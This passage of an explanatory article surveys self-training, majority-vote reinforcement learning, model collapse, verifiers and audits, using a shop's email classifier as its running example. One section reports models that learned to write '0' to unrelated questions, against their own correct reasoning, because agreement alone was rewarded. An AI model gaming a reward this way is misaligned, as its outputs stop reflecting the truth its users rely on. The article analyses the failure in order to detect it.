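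The effect also depends on how noisy the first labels are. If the noise variance in the worked case were 0.2 instead of 1, the first round would raise the risk from 0.27 to 0.29. When the first labels are fairly clean, there is little noise to remove, so self-training mostly removes signal.

If the inputs vary equally in every direction (s = 1), the risk has no U-shape and either falls in every round or rises in every round. At p/n = 2, it falls if the signal power is less than twice the noise variance. But this improvement is of little use, because the rounds only move the model towards predicting zero for every input. When the signal power and noise variance are both 1, the recursion gives a risk of 1.50, then 1.25, then 1.13, and so on towards 1, which is the risk of always predicting zero.

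When the truth combines several patterns, each fades at its own rate. At p/n = 2, a pattern with s = 25 keeps 96% of its weight in each fit, and one with s = 2 keeps 67%. After the first fit and two rounds, 89% of the strong pattern remains but only 30% of the weak one. A word in half of the shop's emails varies far more than one in 2% of them, so the shop's model will probably lose rare kinds of request first, perhaps while its overall error is still falling.

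### Choosing the round without new labels

Wu and colleagues also propose a way to find the best round that needs no separate validation set. It tests each round's model on the examples from the very first fit, which have real, noisy labels. The errors on these examples are misleadingly small, because the first model has already adapted to them, so the criterion corrects each one before squaring it:

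average of [yᵢ − f_t(xᵢ) + M_t × (yᵢ − f₀(xᵢ))]²

Here yᵢ is the original label, f₀ is the first model and f_t is the model after t rounds. The multiplier M_t depends on how closely the first fit followed individual labels and how much of that fit remains after t rounds. As the data set grows, the average approaches the risk plus the noise variance. The noise variance is the same in every round, so the round with the lowest average is the one to keep.

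The proof covers only linear regression on normally distributed inputs. The criterion also assumes that the original labels are right on average, so it cannot detect a mistake they all share.

To see whether the U-shape appears outside linear models, Wu and colleagues trained ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. They corrupted 40% of the first 10,000 labels at random, then used each network to label fresh images and trained a new network from scratch on those labels. The test error fell from 47.7% to 43.6% after two rounds and then rose to 45.0%. With 80% of the labels corrupted, the error was still falling when the experiment ended after four rounds. These results agree with the theory, but training removes random errors most easily, whereas a language model's labelling mistakes usually follow patterns.

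### Classification in few rounds or many

*The Role of Pseudo-Labels in Self-Training Linear Classifiers* (Takahashi, 2026) analyses self-training for classification instead of regression. The data form two round clusters, one per class, and a linear classifier with a penalty on large weights learns to separate them. The classifier starts from a small labelled set and receives a fresh unlabelled batch in each round.

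The best way to run self-training depends on the number of rounds. With only a few, each round should change the classifier a lot, so it should use nearly hard labels and only the emails the classifier is confident about. With many, each round should change the classifier very little, which calls for soft labels, a tiny penalty and batches with clearly more examples than weights. Discarding the uncertain emails then makes little difference.

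Small steps work well because they add less noise for the same progress. Each round turns the classifier towards the correct direction by an amount roughly proportional to the penalty, but adds noise whose variance is proportional to the square of the penalty. A hundred rounds at a hundredth of the penalty therefore turn the classifier about as far as one round at the full penalty, but add only about a hundredth of the noise variance.

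For squared loss, Takahashi derives a formula for the progress. Let M be the squared cosine of the angle between the classifier's direction and the ideal one, so that M is 0 at a right angle and 1 when they line up. In the limit of very small steps,

M = 1 / [1 + (1/M₀ − 1) × e^(−u/T)]

where M₀ is the starting value, u is the number of rounds times the penalty, and T is a constant that depends on the data. A classifier that starts at 0.2 reaches 0.40 when u equals T and 0.83 when u equals 3T. Any starting value above zero eventually leads to 1, so in this model even a very poor first labeller will do.

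Many rounds of self-training come close to the accuracy of a classifier trained on the same number of correctly labelled examples, but only when the classes are equal in size. Takahashi's calculations show a lasting gap even when the split is 49.5 to 50.5. A linear classifier adds up its weighted features and then adds a fixed offset, which reflects how common each class is. The gap arises because the penalty shrinks the weights in every round but not the offset. If 20% of the shop's emails are refund requests, the offset favours "no refund", and after enough rounds it outweighs the email's features. The classifier would then answer "no refund" every time and be right on 80% of emails.

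In practice the shop would have to stop before that happened, when the classifier had not yet found the best direction. Takahashi proposes two remedies. One keeps the offset at the value the first classifier learned from real labels. The other starts with soft labels and gradually makes them harder, which counteracts the shrinking of the weights. Together they nearly close the gap, even with a 20 to 80 split.

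These results are best cases, because Takahashi chose the penalty and the other settings to minimise the true error after the last round. Doing that in practice requires reference labels. The derivation also relies on the replica method, a technique from physics that no one has fully justified mathematically, although simulations matched its predictions well.

### How good the first labeller has to be

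Frei, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Self-training Converts Weak Learners to Strong Learners in Mixture Models*, give a full proof for a similar problem, again with two clusters of equal size and a linear classifier. If the first labeller's error rate is below a fixed threshold, self-training can bring the classifier's error rate within any chosen distance ε of the best possible. This takes a number of unlabelled examples roughly proportional to d/ε², where d is the number of features. Halving ε therefore takes about four times as many emails, but no more reference labels.

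The threshold exists because the proof requires correct labels to have more influence than wrong ones at every step. It is R²/(72·C·U), where C depends on the loss function, and R and U describe how densely the data cluster around their centre. For normally distributed clusters, it is less than 0.2%. Few labellers have an error rate that low, and those that do have little room to improve, so the shop should not use the number as a cut-off. The proof shows that some fixed starting accuracy is enough, however close to perfect the final classifier has to be. Takahashi's less rigorous calculation suggests that the real requirement is much weaker.

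None of these proofs covers language models. Wu and colleagues assume squared loss and a linear model, the proofs by Takahashi and by Frei and colleagues assume linear classifiers and two symmetrical clusters, and all three use fresh inputs in every round. A linear model's features stay fixed, whereas a neural network's features change as it trains. Wu and colleagues leave open whether this change protects the signal or speeds up its loss. For language models, it therefore remains unproved that the error has a single low point, that common patterns outlast rare ones, or that a good enough first labeller guarantees improvement, and the evidence on these questions comes from experiments.

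### Too much training in each round

*Iterative Self-Learning for Expressive Text-to-Speech Synthesis* (Sanders, Henter and colleagues, 2026) shows that results can depend heavily on the amount of training per round. The researchers wanted a system that could speak with a chosen emotion or stress a chosen word, but few recordings are labelled for either. They trained a speech model on a small labelled set, had it label the remaining recordings, trained it further on both, and repeated the cycle. Unlike Wu's procedure, theirs kept the original labelled recordings in the training data throughout.

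The experiments used 3, 10 or 50 epochs per round, where an epoch is one pass through the training data. Training for 50 epochs damaged the labels in both tasks. With 1% of the stress data labelled, the F1 score of the self-made labels fell from about 0.45 to 0.24. F1 penalises both missed and false stresses. In the emotion task, 50 epochs left the labels well below the first model's accuracy at every size of labelled set. Ten epochs gave the steadiest results, though three sometimes did better in late rounds.

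Sanders and colleagues point to earlier findings that neural networks learn simple patterns first and memorise noise later. In a short round, the model therefore learns what the labels have in common, but if the round is long it also memorises their individual mistakes. Reusing the same recordings in every round probably made this worse, because a model that has memorised a wrong label for a recording will give that recording the same label in the next round.

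The benefit of self-training also depended on the size of the labelled set. With 50 labelled recordings (0.5% of the emotion data), the labels never improved. With 1%, their F1 score rose from about 0.33 to 0.40, and with 5% from about 0.35 to over 0.45, mostly in the first round. With 20%, self-training no longer helped. The first model has to be accurate enough to produce useful labels, but if it has already learned most of what it can from the data, further rounds mainly add errors.

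Sanders and colleagues chose a round by comparing each model's labels with held-out human ones. They then trained a new model from scratch on the best round's labels, so that it would benefit from the better labels without the effects of all the earlier training. Listeners preferred its speech to that of a model trained on the first round's labels in three of four comparisons, and the fourth was a tie. The listening tests are stronger evidence than the F1 scores, because picking the highest of several scores on one held-out set exaggerates the improvement.

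### Rewarding the majority answer

Language models can also train on their own majority votes. Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, short for test-time reinforcement learning, used this on questions that came without answers:

1. The model answers a question many times.
2. The most frequent final answer becomes the label.
3. Each attempt earns a reward if its final answer matches the label.
4. Reinforcement learning makes the rewarded attempts more likely, and the updated model goes on to produce the next votes.

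On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for school students, this slightly more than tripled the share of single attempts that Qwen2.5-Math-7B got right (an increase of about 211%). The model trained on these competition questions without seeing their answers. Across tasks, the trained models consistently beat the majority vote of the model they started from, and came close to models trained on the same questions with correct answers.

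Part of the gain comes from voting, which reduces variance. Voting works especially well in mathematics because wrong answers tend to differ from one another. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and each wrong answer at most 5% of the time, the right answer easily wins the vote.

But a successor that learned only the first model's most common answers could not have beaten that model's majority vote, so it must have corrected some of the vote's errors. Methods the model practised on some questions probably also helped on others, and because the labels come from a new vote after each update, the majority answer on harder questions could change.

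In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) use Domingos's decomposition to split the error of the majority vote at a single update, treating the vote as the labeller. More samples make the vote more likely to match the model's most likely answer, but they cannot correct that answer if it is wrong. If the model gets a two-answer question right 40% of the time, a majority vote over 65 samples is wrong about 95% of the time.

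The bias can't be detected from the votes, so Wang and colleagues try to limit only the damage from the variance. Their method makes more cautious updates on questions where the votes are split, and it matched or beat the strongest competing method in 24 of 30 tests.

Repeating the process widens small differences in initial accuracy. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) argues that rewarding the majority answer pushes its probability towards 1, whether or not that answer is correct. Suppose each update doubles the odds of the majority answer. If the model starts out right 55% of the time on a question, it will be right 71%, 83% and 91% of the time after one, two and three updates. If it starts at 45%, it will fall to 29%, 17% and 9%. This example treats each question separately, so it leaves out the transfer between questions that probably explains the gains on AIME.

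### Collapse and its signs

Transfer can also fail badly. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat and colleagues (2025) used the same kind of reward. At first their models did about as well as models trained on correct answers. Later the models began giving consistent answers instead of correct ones, and their performance could collapse.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that after 846 training steps on science questions, Qwen2.5-3B gave 0 as its final answer to two unrelated problems, one about preparing a sugar solution and the other about the top speed of a wheel. In both cases, the model worked out the correct answer in its reasoning but then wrote 0. All its attempts earned the full reward because they gave the same final answer.

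The reward depends only on agreement, and the easiest way to agree is to give the same answer to every question. Training can therefore do more than entrench an error the first model already made, and the final bias can be much larger than any measurement of the first model would suggest.

High agreement is not a warning sign in itself, because successful training raises it too. These are more telling:

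- The model gives the same final answer to many unrelated questions.
- The final answer contradicts the reasoning before it.
- The reward keeps rising while accuracy on questions with reference labels falls.

The third is the most reliable, since it would also catch a model that gave different wrong answers to different questions. The first needs no reference labels but may appear only once the damage is severe. In practice, the shop could track the share of emails that each round's model labels "refund". If that share drifts from 20% towards zero while the mix of incoming emails stays the same, the labels are getting worse.

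Several newer methods try to prevent collapse. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) accepts a majority answer as a label only when agreement is strong, and also uses negative labels, which mark answers as probably wrong without identifying the right one. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), TTRL-Guard intervenes when correct answers start to disappear from the votes, before a wrong answer can dominate them. The survey notes that the reward in such methods still comes from the model's own answers, so they reduce the risk of collapse but don't remove it.

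When a question has more than one correct answer, rewarding only the majority answer counts the others as mistakes. *MS-TTRL* (2026) addresses this problem. Most methods of this kind still judge an answer by how often the model gives it.

### When the shop should stop

The shop should choose a stopping rule before the first round. The simplest is to set aside some emails with reference labels, score each round's model on them, and keep the model that scores best. With two classes, the shop can save effort by checking only the emails on which successive models disagree, as it did when comparing a successor with its labeller.

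A team repeating the process should again score the less common kinds of request separately, because both the linear theory and the results on unequal classes suggest that these get worse first. It should also save the model and the labels from every round. Because scores vary by chance, a single bad round doesn't prove that the error has passed its lowest point, so it can make sense to run one more round before going back to the best one.

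If the shop can't afford any reference labels, it should run one short round at most. The speech study's emotion labels improved most in the first round. Without reference labels, the shop couldn't tell whether a second round had removed more noise or started removing the signal.

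## Adding outside information to the labels

If the labelling model mislabels every email that mentions a voucher, averaging its labels or training later models on them won't reliably correct the mistake. The correction has to come from a source other than the model, such as a person who reads the email or a check by the shop of what the customer did next.

### Confidence filtering

The cheapest thing to try is *confidence filtering*, which keeps a label only if the labeller gives it a high probability or repeats it across several attempts. It adds no outside information, so it works only as well as confidence predicts correctness. Suppose the shop's labeller has processed 1,000 emails:

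| Kind of email | Emails | Right labels | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 700 | 700 | high |
| Ambiguous | 200 | 120 | low |
| Mentions a voucher | 100 | 10 | high |

Dropping the low-confidence labels raises the share of correct labels from 83% to 89%. But all 90 voucher mistakes remain, and the successor will learn them. They now make up 11% of the training labels instead of 9%. The filter did remove the 80 mistakes on ambiguous emails, but if those were scattered, a simple successor would have averaged most of them out anyway.

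Filtering can still help where confident answers are nearly always right. *MILES* (Tong and Gong, 2026) describes a system that collects short instructions from problems on which a language model's sampled answers agree, and uses them to guide the model through problems on which its answers differ. On AIME 2024, GPT-4.1-mini scored 66.4% with this system, compared with 59.7% for a vote among its answers and 48.7% for single attempts. The system can run without reference answers, but it then counts problems the model consistently gets wrong as successes and collects instructions from them too.

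### When the first labels are unrepresentative

Confidence is especially misleading when the model learned from an unusual sample. Odonnat, Feofanov and Redko (2024), in *Leveraging Ensemble Diversity for Robust Self-Training*, tested this on 13 data sets with 29 to 299 reference labels each. They chose the labelled examples either at random or by a biased procedure that favoured the extremes of each class. They trained a small neural network on these examples and used it to label the rest. They then added every label it gave a probability above 0.8 to the training set and retrained the network, for up to five rounds.

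| Data set | Choice of labelled examples | Accuracy before self-training | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | random | 96.5% | 96.9% |
| Mushrooms | biased | 69.5% | 54.1% |
| Phishing | random | 88.5% | 89.4% |
| Phishing | biased | 67.4% | 65.3% |
| Digits | random | 81.4% | 84.3% |
| Digits | biased | 75.7% | 80.9% |

Self-training improved average accuracy on all 13 data sets when the examples were selected at random, but reduced it on five when the selection was biased. Only the drop on Mushrooms was large compared with the variation between repeated runs. A different table in the paper lists accuracy after self-training on Mushrooms as 59.5%, which would still be a loss of ten points. Setting the threshold another way, by estimating the error among the accepted labels, slightly improved accuracy on Mushrooms. So self-training isn't always harmful when selection is biased,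 but it can't be relied on to help.

Cross-validation did not show that the biased sample was worse. Odonnat and colleagues held out each labelled example in turn, trained on the others, and tested on the one left out. On all three data sets where they tried this, the biased sample scored higher than the random one, although its classifiers did much worse on new data. The held-out examples came from the same unusual sample as the training examples, so they were easy to predict. The shop would have the same problem if it took its reference labels from emails that staff had already tagged, since staff probably tag the straightforward ones first.

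Their remedy changes how to measure confidence. They train five linear classifiers that all have to fit the reference labels but otherwise disagree as much as possible on the unlabelled examples. Confidence in an example is then

s(x) = average over all pairs of classifiers of h₁(x) · h₂(x)

where h₁(x) and h₂(x) are the two classifiers' lists of class probabilities, and the dot means multiplying them class by class and adding up. If two classifiers both give "refund" 0.9, their score is 0.81 + 0.01, or 0.82. If one gives it 0.9 and the other 0.1, the score is 0.18. A low score means that the reference labels leave the answer open, which a single classifier's probability can hide.

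Self-training with this measure reached 77.4% on Phishing with biased selection, ten points above the classifier without self-training. The measure helped the fixed-threshold method on 8 of the 13 data sets, but with randomly chosen labels it slightly lowered accuracy on most of them. It makes better use of the existing reference labels, but it can't catch a mistake that all five classifiers make.

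### Human labels on a subset

The shop can instead pay people to correct some of the labels, but it has to decide which ones. Lu and Smith tried two ways of choosing when they trained small classifiers on language-model labels. In the first, they used human labels where the language model was least certain. In the second, they prompted the model several times with different worked examples and used human labels where the model's label changed.

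| Task | Model's labels only | Uncertain labels replaced | Changing labels replaced | Human labels only | Gap closed by replacing changing labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 93.0% | 93.3% | 93.5% | 93.8% | 57% |
| Product categories | 92.7% | 91.8% | 95.1% | 96.3% | 68% |
| Political stance | 71.5% | 71.1% | 81.6% | 83.6% | 84% |
| Offensive posts | 83.9% | 81.6% | 89.2% | 91.1% | 73% |

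Lu and Smith conclude that the two strategies recover only 60–75% of the gap to human labels. Their accuracy figures roughly support this for the second strategy but not for the first, which closed about a third of a very small gap on film reviews and reduced accuracy on the other three tasks, even though it replaced model-made labels with human ones. The first strategy also raised macro-F1 on offensive posts from 56.5 to 61.4, so some accuracy may have been lost in exchange for better results on rare classes.

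They also say that neither strategy makes training stable, which seems too pessimistic about the second. On political stance, the share of texts that received the same answer in all five training runs rose from 30.5% to 81.5%, almost as high as with human labels. The two strategies may have replaced different numbers of labels, which makes them harder to compare. But the second could plausibly work better because changing the examples in the prompt exposes mistakes that depend on the prompt, including ones that the model makes confidently with any single prompt.

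Neither strategy would find the voucher mistakes if the labeller makes them confidently with every prompt. The shop should therefore spend part of its budget on randomly chosen emails. In the table of 1,000 emails, the 200 least certain labels include no voucher mistakes, while 200 random ones would include about 18. Once the shop notices the pattern, it can search for "voucher" and correct those labels.

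### Training a verifier on a few labels

A small set of human labels can also teach a second model to recognise bad labels. In *Scaling LLM Reasoning from Minimal Labels*, Kato, Chu and colleagues (2026) did this for mathematics problems:

1. A language model with 0.5 billion parameters answered 200 problems that had reference answers.
2. A copy of the same model learned from these attempts to predict whether an answer was right. This copy was the *verifier*.
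3. The first model answered 100,000 problems without reference answers.
4. The researchers kept the 2,911 answers that the verifier accepted with the greatest confidence, and trained the first model on them and the original 200.

| Training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No further training | 25.2% |
| 200 reference answers | 26.6% |
| The same, plus all 100,000 self-made answers | 25.6% |
| The same, plus the 34,731 answers the verifier accepted | 27.4% |
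| The same, plus the 2,911 most confidently accepted | 30.1% |
| 3,000 reference answers | 30.6% |

Adding all of the model's own answers to the 200 reference answers gave slightly worse results than training on the reference answers alone. Adding only those that passed the strictest filter did nearly as well as training on 3,000 reference answers. The test had only 500 problems, so each figure has a margin of error of about four points. Kato and colleagues also used 500 more problems with reference answers to decide when to stop training and how strictly to filter, so the method saves fewer reference answers than a comparison of 200 with 3,000 suggests. A second experiment, on questions about images, showed the same pattern with smaller differences.

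This method still filters by confidence, but it uses the confidence of a verifier trained on reference answers to recognise wrong attempts. That probably explains why it worked here when the labeller's own uncertainty was a poor guide in Lu and Smith's experiments. But the verifier can recognise only the kinds of mistake that its training examples contain. If 2% of emails ask for an exchange, 200 random examples will include about four, which is too few to learn from. Starting the verifier from a copy of the labeller also makes the two more likely to share blind spots.

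### Keeping real labels in the mix

Once the shop has some reference labels, it can keep them in the training data in every round. This limits what *Enhancing Self-Training Methods* (Radhakrishnan, Davis and colleagues, 2023) calls *confirmation bias*, where each model fits its predecessor's mistakes and further entrenches them.

Keeping the real labels in the training data doesn't always prevent harm. In one study, the basic method trained on both real labels and the model's own. It improved accuracy on two image data sets, but on CIFAR-100 it reduced accuracy from 63.9% to 62.2% with soft labels and 59.2% with hard ones. The first classifier was least accurate on CIFAR-100, so its labels contained the most mistakes. Continuing to train the existing network in each round, instead of starting from scratch, raised the CIFAR-100 result to 65.9%.

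Real labels can have little influence when the model's own labels greatly outnumber them. Another of the data sets had 1,000 real labels and 70,000 unlabelled images, so a random batch of 100 would contain only one or two real labels on average. Radhakrishnan and colleagues propose filling a fixed share of every batch with real labels and giving the two kinds equal weight in the loss. If the labelled set is very small, its examples then repeat many times, and the model may memorise them.

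How many real labels it takes depends on how consistent the mistake is. Suppose 10,000 emails mention a voucher, the labeller mislabels 80% of them, and the successor learns whichever answer has more support. With R correct human labels in place of the model's, each counting w times, the right answer wins when

w × R + 0.2 × (10,000 − R) > 0.8 × (10,000 − R)

The shop needs more than 3,750 human labels on these emails if every label counts equally, or about 570 if each human label counts as much as ten model labels. If the shop spread the same number of human labels over all 100,000 emails, only a tenth of those labels would fall where the mistake is.

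### Model collapse

Real data matter even more when a model writes the training examples as well as labelling them. Suppose the shop has 1,000 real emails, two of which concern a rare problem. A model learns from them and writes 1,000 new emails, the next model learns only from those, and so on. Even if every model learns the frequencies in its training data perfectly, the first artificial batch has a 14% chance of containing no emails about the rare problem. Once a batch has none, no later model can learn about the problem. The chance of this happening is about 54% within five rounds and 71% within ten.

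This loss of rare cases under repeated training on generated data is part of what researchers call *model collapse*. The damage depends heavily on whether each new batch replaces the earlier data or is added to it. If the shop keeps the original 1,000 emails, the two rare ones stay in the training data, though their share may shrink.

A similar calculation applies to numbers. Suppose each model learns the average handling time from its data and generates 1,000 new times around that average with the correct spread. The first average has variance v because it comes from a limited sample. Each new batch adds sampling error.

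- If each batch replaces the last, the errors add up in full. After nine artificial batches the variance is 10v, and it keeps growing.
- If the batches accumulate, the first artificial batch makes up half the data, the second a third, and so on. Each contributes its error only in that proportion, so the variance is v × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …). After nine batches it is 1.55v, and it never exceeds 1.65v.

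The limit holds only because every model in this example is right on average. If each model produced slightly fewer rare cases than it had seen, or if the shop filtered out unusual cases, accumulation would slow the loss without removing its cause.

Model collapse is a different problem from a repeated labelling error. It can begin with an accurate model and arises because each sample misses something. A repeated labelling error is present in the first batch, however large that batch is, and accumulation preserves it along with everything else. If the labeller has wrongly marked every voucher email "no refund", those labels are still wrong after ten rounds.

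The shop's original plan also avoids one cause of collapse, because it labels real emails. Lu and Smith point out that labelling real texts is better in theory than generating both text and label, because real texts contain no modelling error. They still describe their classifiers' failures on rare classes as a mild form of model collapse, citing Shumailov and colleagues (2024). Entrenched error seems the better description, because they trained on real texts for a single round and the language model that wrote the labels already did badly on the rare classes.

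### Checks that a wrong answer can fail

Some tasks have a test that can reject a wrong answer even if nobody has written down the right one. Running a program can show that it crashes or gives the wrong output, and a proof checker rejects a proof if any step breaks the formal rules. These checks add information that doesn't come from the labelling model, but only about what they test. A program can pass every test and still fail on an untested input, and a valid proof may prove something other than the intended claim.

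A weak check may add almost no information. In *Compositional Self-Improvement*, Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a small language model write Bash pipelines, which are chains of text-processing commands. The only filter checked that each pipeline was grammatically valid. It rejected none of the 42,556 labels, but running the pipelines showed that 9% were wrong in the first round and 19% in the third.

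When a model learns from rewards for passing a strong check, it earns no reward if it never produces a correct answer. Shin and colleagues observed this on a task that required applying five operations to a string of letters, where accuracy stayed at 0% with reinforcement learning alone. When the model first trained on 512 model-made labels, 77% of them correct, its accuracy rose to 11.5%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 19.2%. On a task that combined three Python functions, the same sequence raised accuracy from 3.3% to 22.1% and then to 55.6%. Training on the imperfect labels helped the model succeed some of the time, and reinforcement learning could then reward the attempts that passed the check.

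The shop can't run an email as a program, but it can record what happens afterwards. If it treats an email as "no refund" and the customer writes back to demand one, the label was probably wrong. Silence doesn't show that the label was right, because some customers will give up without complaining.

### Composing labels from easier parts

A labeller that fails on a hard item may still be reliable on its parts. The main experiments of Shin and colleagues use this to build labels. In one of them, a model had to find a route through a grid with walls:

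1. The model learned from 200,000 examples to find routes through single rooms.
2. The researchers joined two rooms with a corridor. They took the model's route through each room and inserted the known moves along the corridor, which gave a label for the whole grid.
3. The model trained on these composed labels, so that it could find the whole route in one go.
4. Each further round added a room, up to 13 rooms after 12 rounds.

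In the first round, 99.1% of the composed labels for the newly added size were correct, and 93.8% were correct in the twelfth. The labels the model made directly for whole grids were all wrong in every round. After training on composed labels, the model solved 80.9% of grids with 2 to 13 rooms and 47% of those with 13 rooms. It solved none when trained on its direct labels.

People supplied the outside information here, which is the rule for splitting a grid and joining the routes. When the researchers split the test grids for the first model and joined its routes, it solved 88.6% without any further training, more than the trained model did. In this task, training transferred the rule's benefit, with some loss, to a model that no longer needed the rule.

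Small errors in the parts add up. The first model was right on 99.4% of single rooms. If its errors were independent, it would get all 13 routes right 92.5% of the time, close to the 93.8% observed. With a first model that was right on only 79.9% of single rooms, 62% of the labels for two rooms and 23% of the labels for 13 rooms were correct. The final model then averaged 19.4%.

The joining rule can also be wrong. Shin and colleagues prove that

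share of wrong labels ≤ share with a wrong part + share that the rule gets wrong even with correct parts

Their addition task illustrates the second term. The rule splits long numbers into blocks, adds each pair of blocks and writes the results side by side. It correctly gives 3377 for 1133 + 2244, but for 1160 + 2245 it joins 33 and 105 into 33105 instead of 3405, because it ignores the carry. Without a filter, the share of correct labels fell from 38% to 3%, and the final model solved a third of the longer sums. When the researchers discarded every sum with a carry between blocks, over 96% of labels were correct and the final model solved 93.7% of the longer sums. The model also learned to handle carries between blocks, probably because it had seen carries within blocks.

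This filter worked where confidence filters struggle because the researchers knew exactly when the rule would fail. They also tested a filter based on answer length on labels for whole sums, but it let through wrong answers of the right length, and the model progressed from eight digits to nine and then no further in 16 rounds.

Correct labels can then improve the successor, subject to a limit. Suppose the labels are wrong on a share ρ of the items. A successor that fits the labels at least as well as the true answers do will differ from the labels on at most ρ of the items, so it is wrong on at most 2ρ. Shin and colleagues add terms to this bound for a limited sample and imperfect training. The bound covers only items that pass the filter.

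The approach also helped outside artificial tasks, though less. On questions that require combining two facts, Qwen3.5-9B's labels were correct 65% of the time when it composed them from its answers to simpler questions, and 53% of the time when it labeled the questions directly. After three rounds, with questions of up to four facts, the model trained on composed labels was 17 percentage points more accurate than the one trained on direct labels.

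The shop could split its own question into two: does the customer want to return something, and would they accept anything other than money? This helps if the labeller answers both well. If it marks everyone who mentions a voucher as willing to accept one, the combined label contains the same mistake as before, but the shop can now see which answer caused it.

### Auditing for entrenched error

None of these methods guarantees that the shop has found the labeller's repeated mistakes, so it needs an audit. Checking whether the models agree can't replace the audit, because a successor that has learned a mistake will produce labels that match the labeller's wrong ones, and later its own.

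Suppose 98% of emails are ordinary and 2% ask for an exchange. The table follows the shop's models over two rounds of training, assuming that each model has the same chance of being right on every email of a given kind:

| | Labeller | First successor | Second successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary emails | 88% | 94% | 95% |
| Accuracy on exchange emails | 45% | 25% | 10% |
| **Overall accuracy** | **87.1%** | **92.6%** | **93.3%** |
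| Agreement between two runs, ordinary emails | 79% | 89% | 91% |
| Agreement between two runs, exchange emails | 51% | 63% | 82% |

Overall accuracy rises in both rounds, but accuracy on exchange emails falls by more than three quarters. Agreement rises for both kinds of email, even though the models are becoming consistently wrong about exchanges. Detecting this requires reference labels, scored separately for the two kinds.

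A useful audit has four parts:

1. **Hold out independent reference labels.** The shop should draw them at random from the emails it expects to receive, including any that a filter would discard, and never use them for training or for setting a threshold. If it uses one set to choose the best round, it needs another to measure how good that round is.
2. **Score each kind of email in each round.** The rare kinds again need a sample of their own.
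3. **Check the labels as well as the model.** A slice can fail because its labels are wrong or because it has hardly any labels, and these need different remedies.
4. **Inspect unexplained confidence.** The shop should list the emails on which the model has become much more confident since the previous round, remove those that a person or a later event has confirmed, and have someone read a random sample of the rest.

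The third part matters because accurate labels can still leave out cases the model needs to learn. In another task, Shin and colleagues trained a model to find the longest run of a repeated symbol in a string. They labelled long strings by joining two shorter ones and taking the longer of the two runs, and discarded strings where a run might continue across the join. About 99% of the remaining labels were correct, and the final model was right on 97.6% of longer strings. But its accuracy was close to zero when a run crossed the middle and was three symbols longer than any run in either half. No composed label contained a run longer than those in the original short strings.

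More rounds or a stricter filter wouldn't have helped, because neither supplies the missing examples. Bash pipelines had a milder version of the same gap. The model had learned every command individually, but its accuracy fell from 88% on pipelines whose commands had all appeared in training pipelines to 46% on pipelines where none had.

The shop shouldn't use the sample in the fourth part to estimate overall accuracy, because it chose those emails for being suspicious. If the sample contains a cluster of exchange emails with the wrong label, the shop can pay for human labels on more exchange emails and give those labels extra weight in training. It should then test the new model on fresh exchange emails, because the ones used for the correction are no longer independent.

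## Using AI verdicts as measurements

Suppose the shop's language model now writes replies to customers as well as sorting their emails. The shop wants to know what share of the replies is good, but its employees cannot read thousands of them. An AI judge can, so the shop could report the share the judge approves as an estimate. Even if no model trains on the judge's verdicts, a misleading estimate could lead the shop to keep the worse of two models.

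The shop first has to decide what makes a reply "good". If it means applying the refund policy correctly, the reference is a fact that one careful employee can establish with the policy at hand. If it means that customers find the reply polite, the reference is an average of many opinions, so a single customer can't supply it.

Published evaluations of AI judges don't always have a clear standard for comparison. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports how well AI judges rate 54 directories of code, but human experts scored only 15 of them. A model calibrated against those experts labelled the other 39, so the reported agreement is mostly between models. The paper lists this among its weaknesses.

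### Estimating a group's opinion

When the reference is a group's average opinion, a model can sometimes estimate it better than a few members of the group can. Amin and colleagues tested this on 120 online comments. For each comment, at least 50 American crowd workers from a given group (women, men or non-binary people) said whether they personally found it toxic, and the share who did became the reference.

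Other people and several language models then estimated that share without seeing any ratings, by answering questions such as "What percentage of women would find this comment toxic?" In all three groups, a single estimate from a GPT model had a lower squared error than a single person's estimate. The people tended to guess too low. The models had less bias, and their estimates varied far less.

One model estimate was also about as accurate as the average of 3 to 5 women's own ratings. This is possible, even though the women were reporting their own opinions and the model had to guess them, because a single yes-or-no rating is a poor estimate of a percentage. If 60% of women find a comment toxic, one woman's rating has an expected squared error of 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24, and the average of four has 0.06. A model that misses the true share by 24 points has a squared error of 0.058, slightly less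 than that of four raters. The result therefore reflects how imprecise a few ratings are as much as how well the model predicts women's views. With 50 ratings, the expected squared error falls to about 0.005, which a model can match only by coming within 7 points of the true share.

Averaging repeated estimates from the same model did little to reduce the error, because most of it was bias. Raising the temperature also had little effect. Mixing models from different families reduced the error modestly, but the mixture was often still worse than the best single model.

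The choice of model mattered much more, enough to determine whether the model beat people. Larger models were usually better, though some mid-sized ones beat larger models from other families. Adding a definition of toxicity, a scale or examples to the prompt could turn underestimates into overestimates.

Amin and colleagues also compared versions of the Ministral 3 models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Post-training cut the variance by about a factor of ten but generally increased the bias.

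Step-by-step reasoning sometimes made the models worse at estimating what share of a group would object to a comment, especially when the group was non-binary people. The models' written reasoning suggests that they drifted towards deciding whether the comment met a definition of toxicity. If a comment meets the definition but only 40% of the group objects to it, this could push the estimate towards 100%. The effect varied between models, because an upward shift can help a model that would otherwise guess too low.

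### Small and specific groups

The models did worse on groups about which they probably had less information. Amin and colleagues tested one model on DICES, a set of chatbot conversations with more than 100 safety ratings each. The model's error rose each time they defined the group more narrowly, for example by adding education and gender to race. Its error was also generally higher for less common racial groups. In the toxicity data, people were better than most models at predicting which comments men and non-binary people would differ on.

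But people also made larger errors when judging for a group they didn't belong to, most clearly when women estimated men's opinions. Amin and colleagues suggest that a person may both picture the wrong members of the group and project their own standards onto them. If each mistake lowers the estimate by 10 points, the total error is 20 points, or 0.2. Its square is 0.04, twice the sum of the two separate squares.

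These experiments cover only toxicity and chatbot safety, and Amin and colleagues warn against extending the results to politics, taste or moral values without new tests. They also note that people affected by some decisions should have a say in them, even if a model could estimate their average opinion more accurately. The shop could reasonably use a model to estimate how polite its customers in general find a reply. It should ask small groups directly, such as customers who write in a second language.

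### Correcting the judge's score

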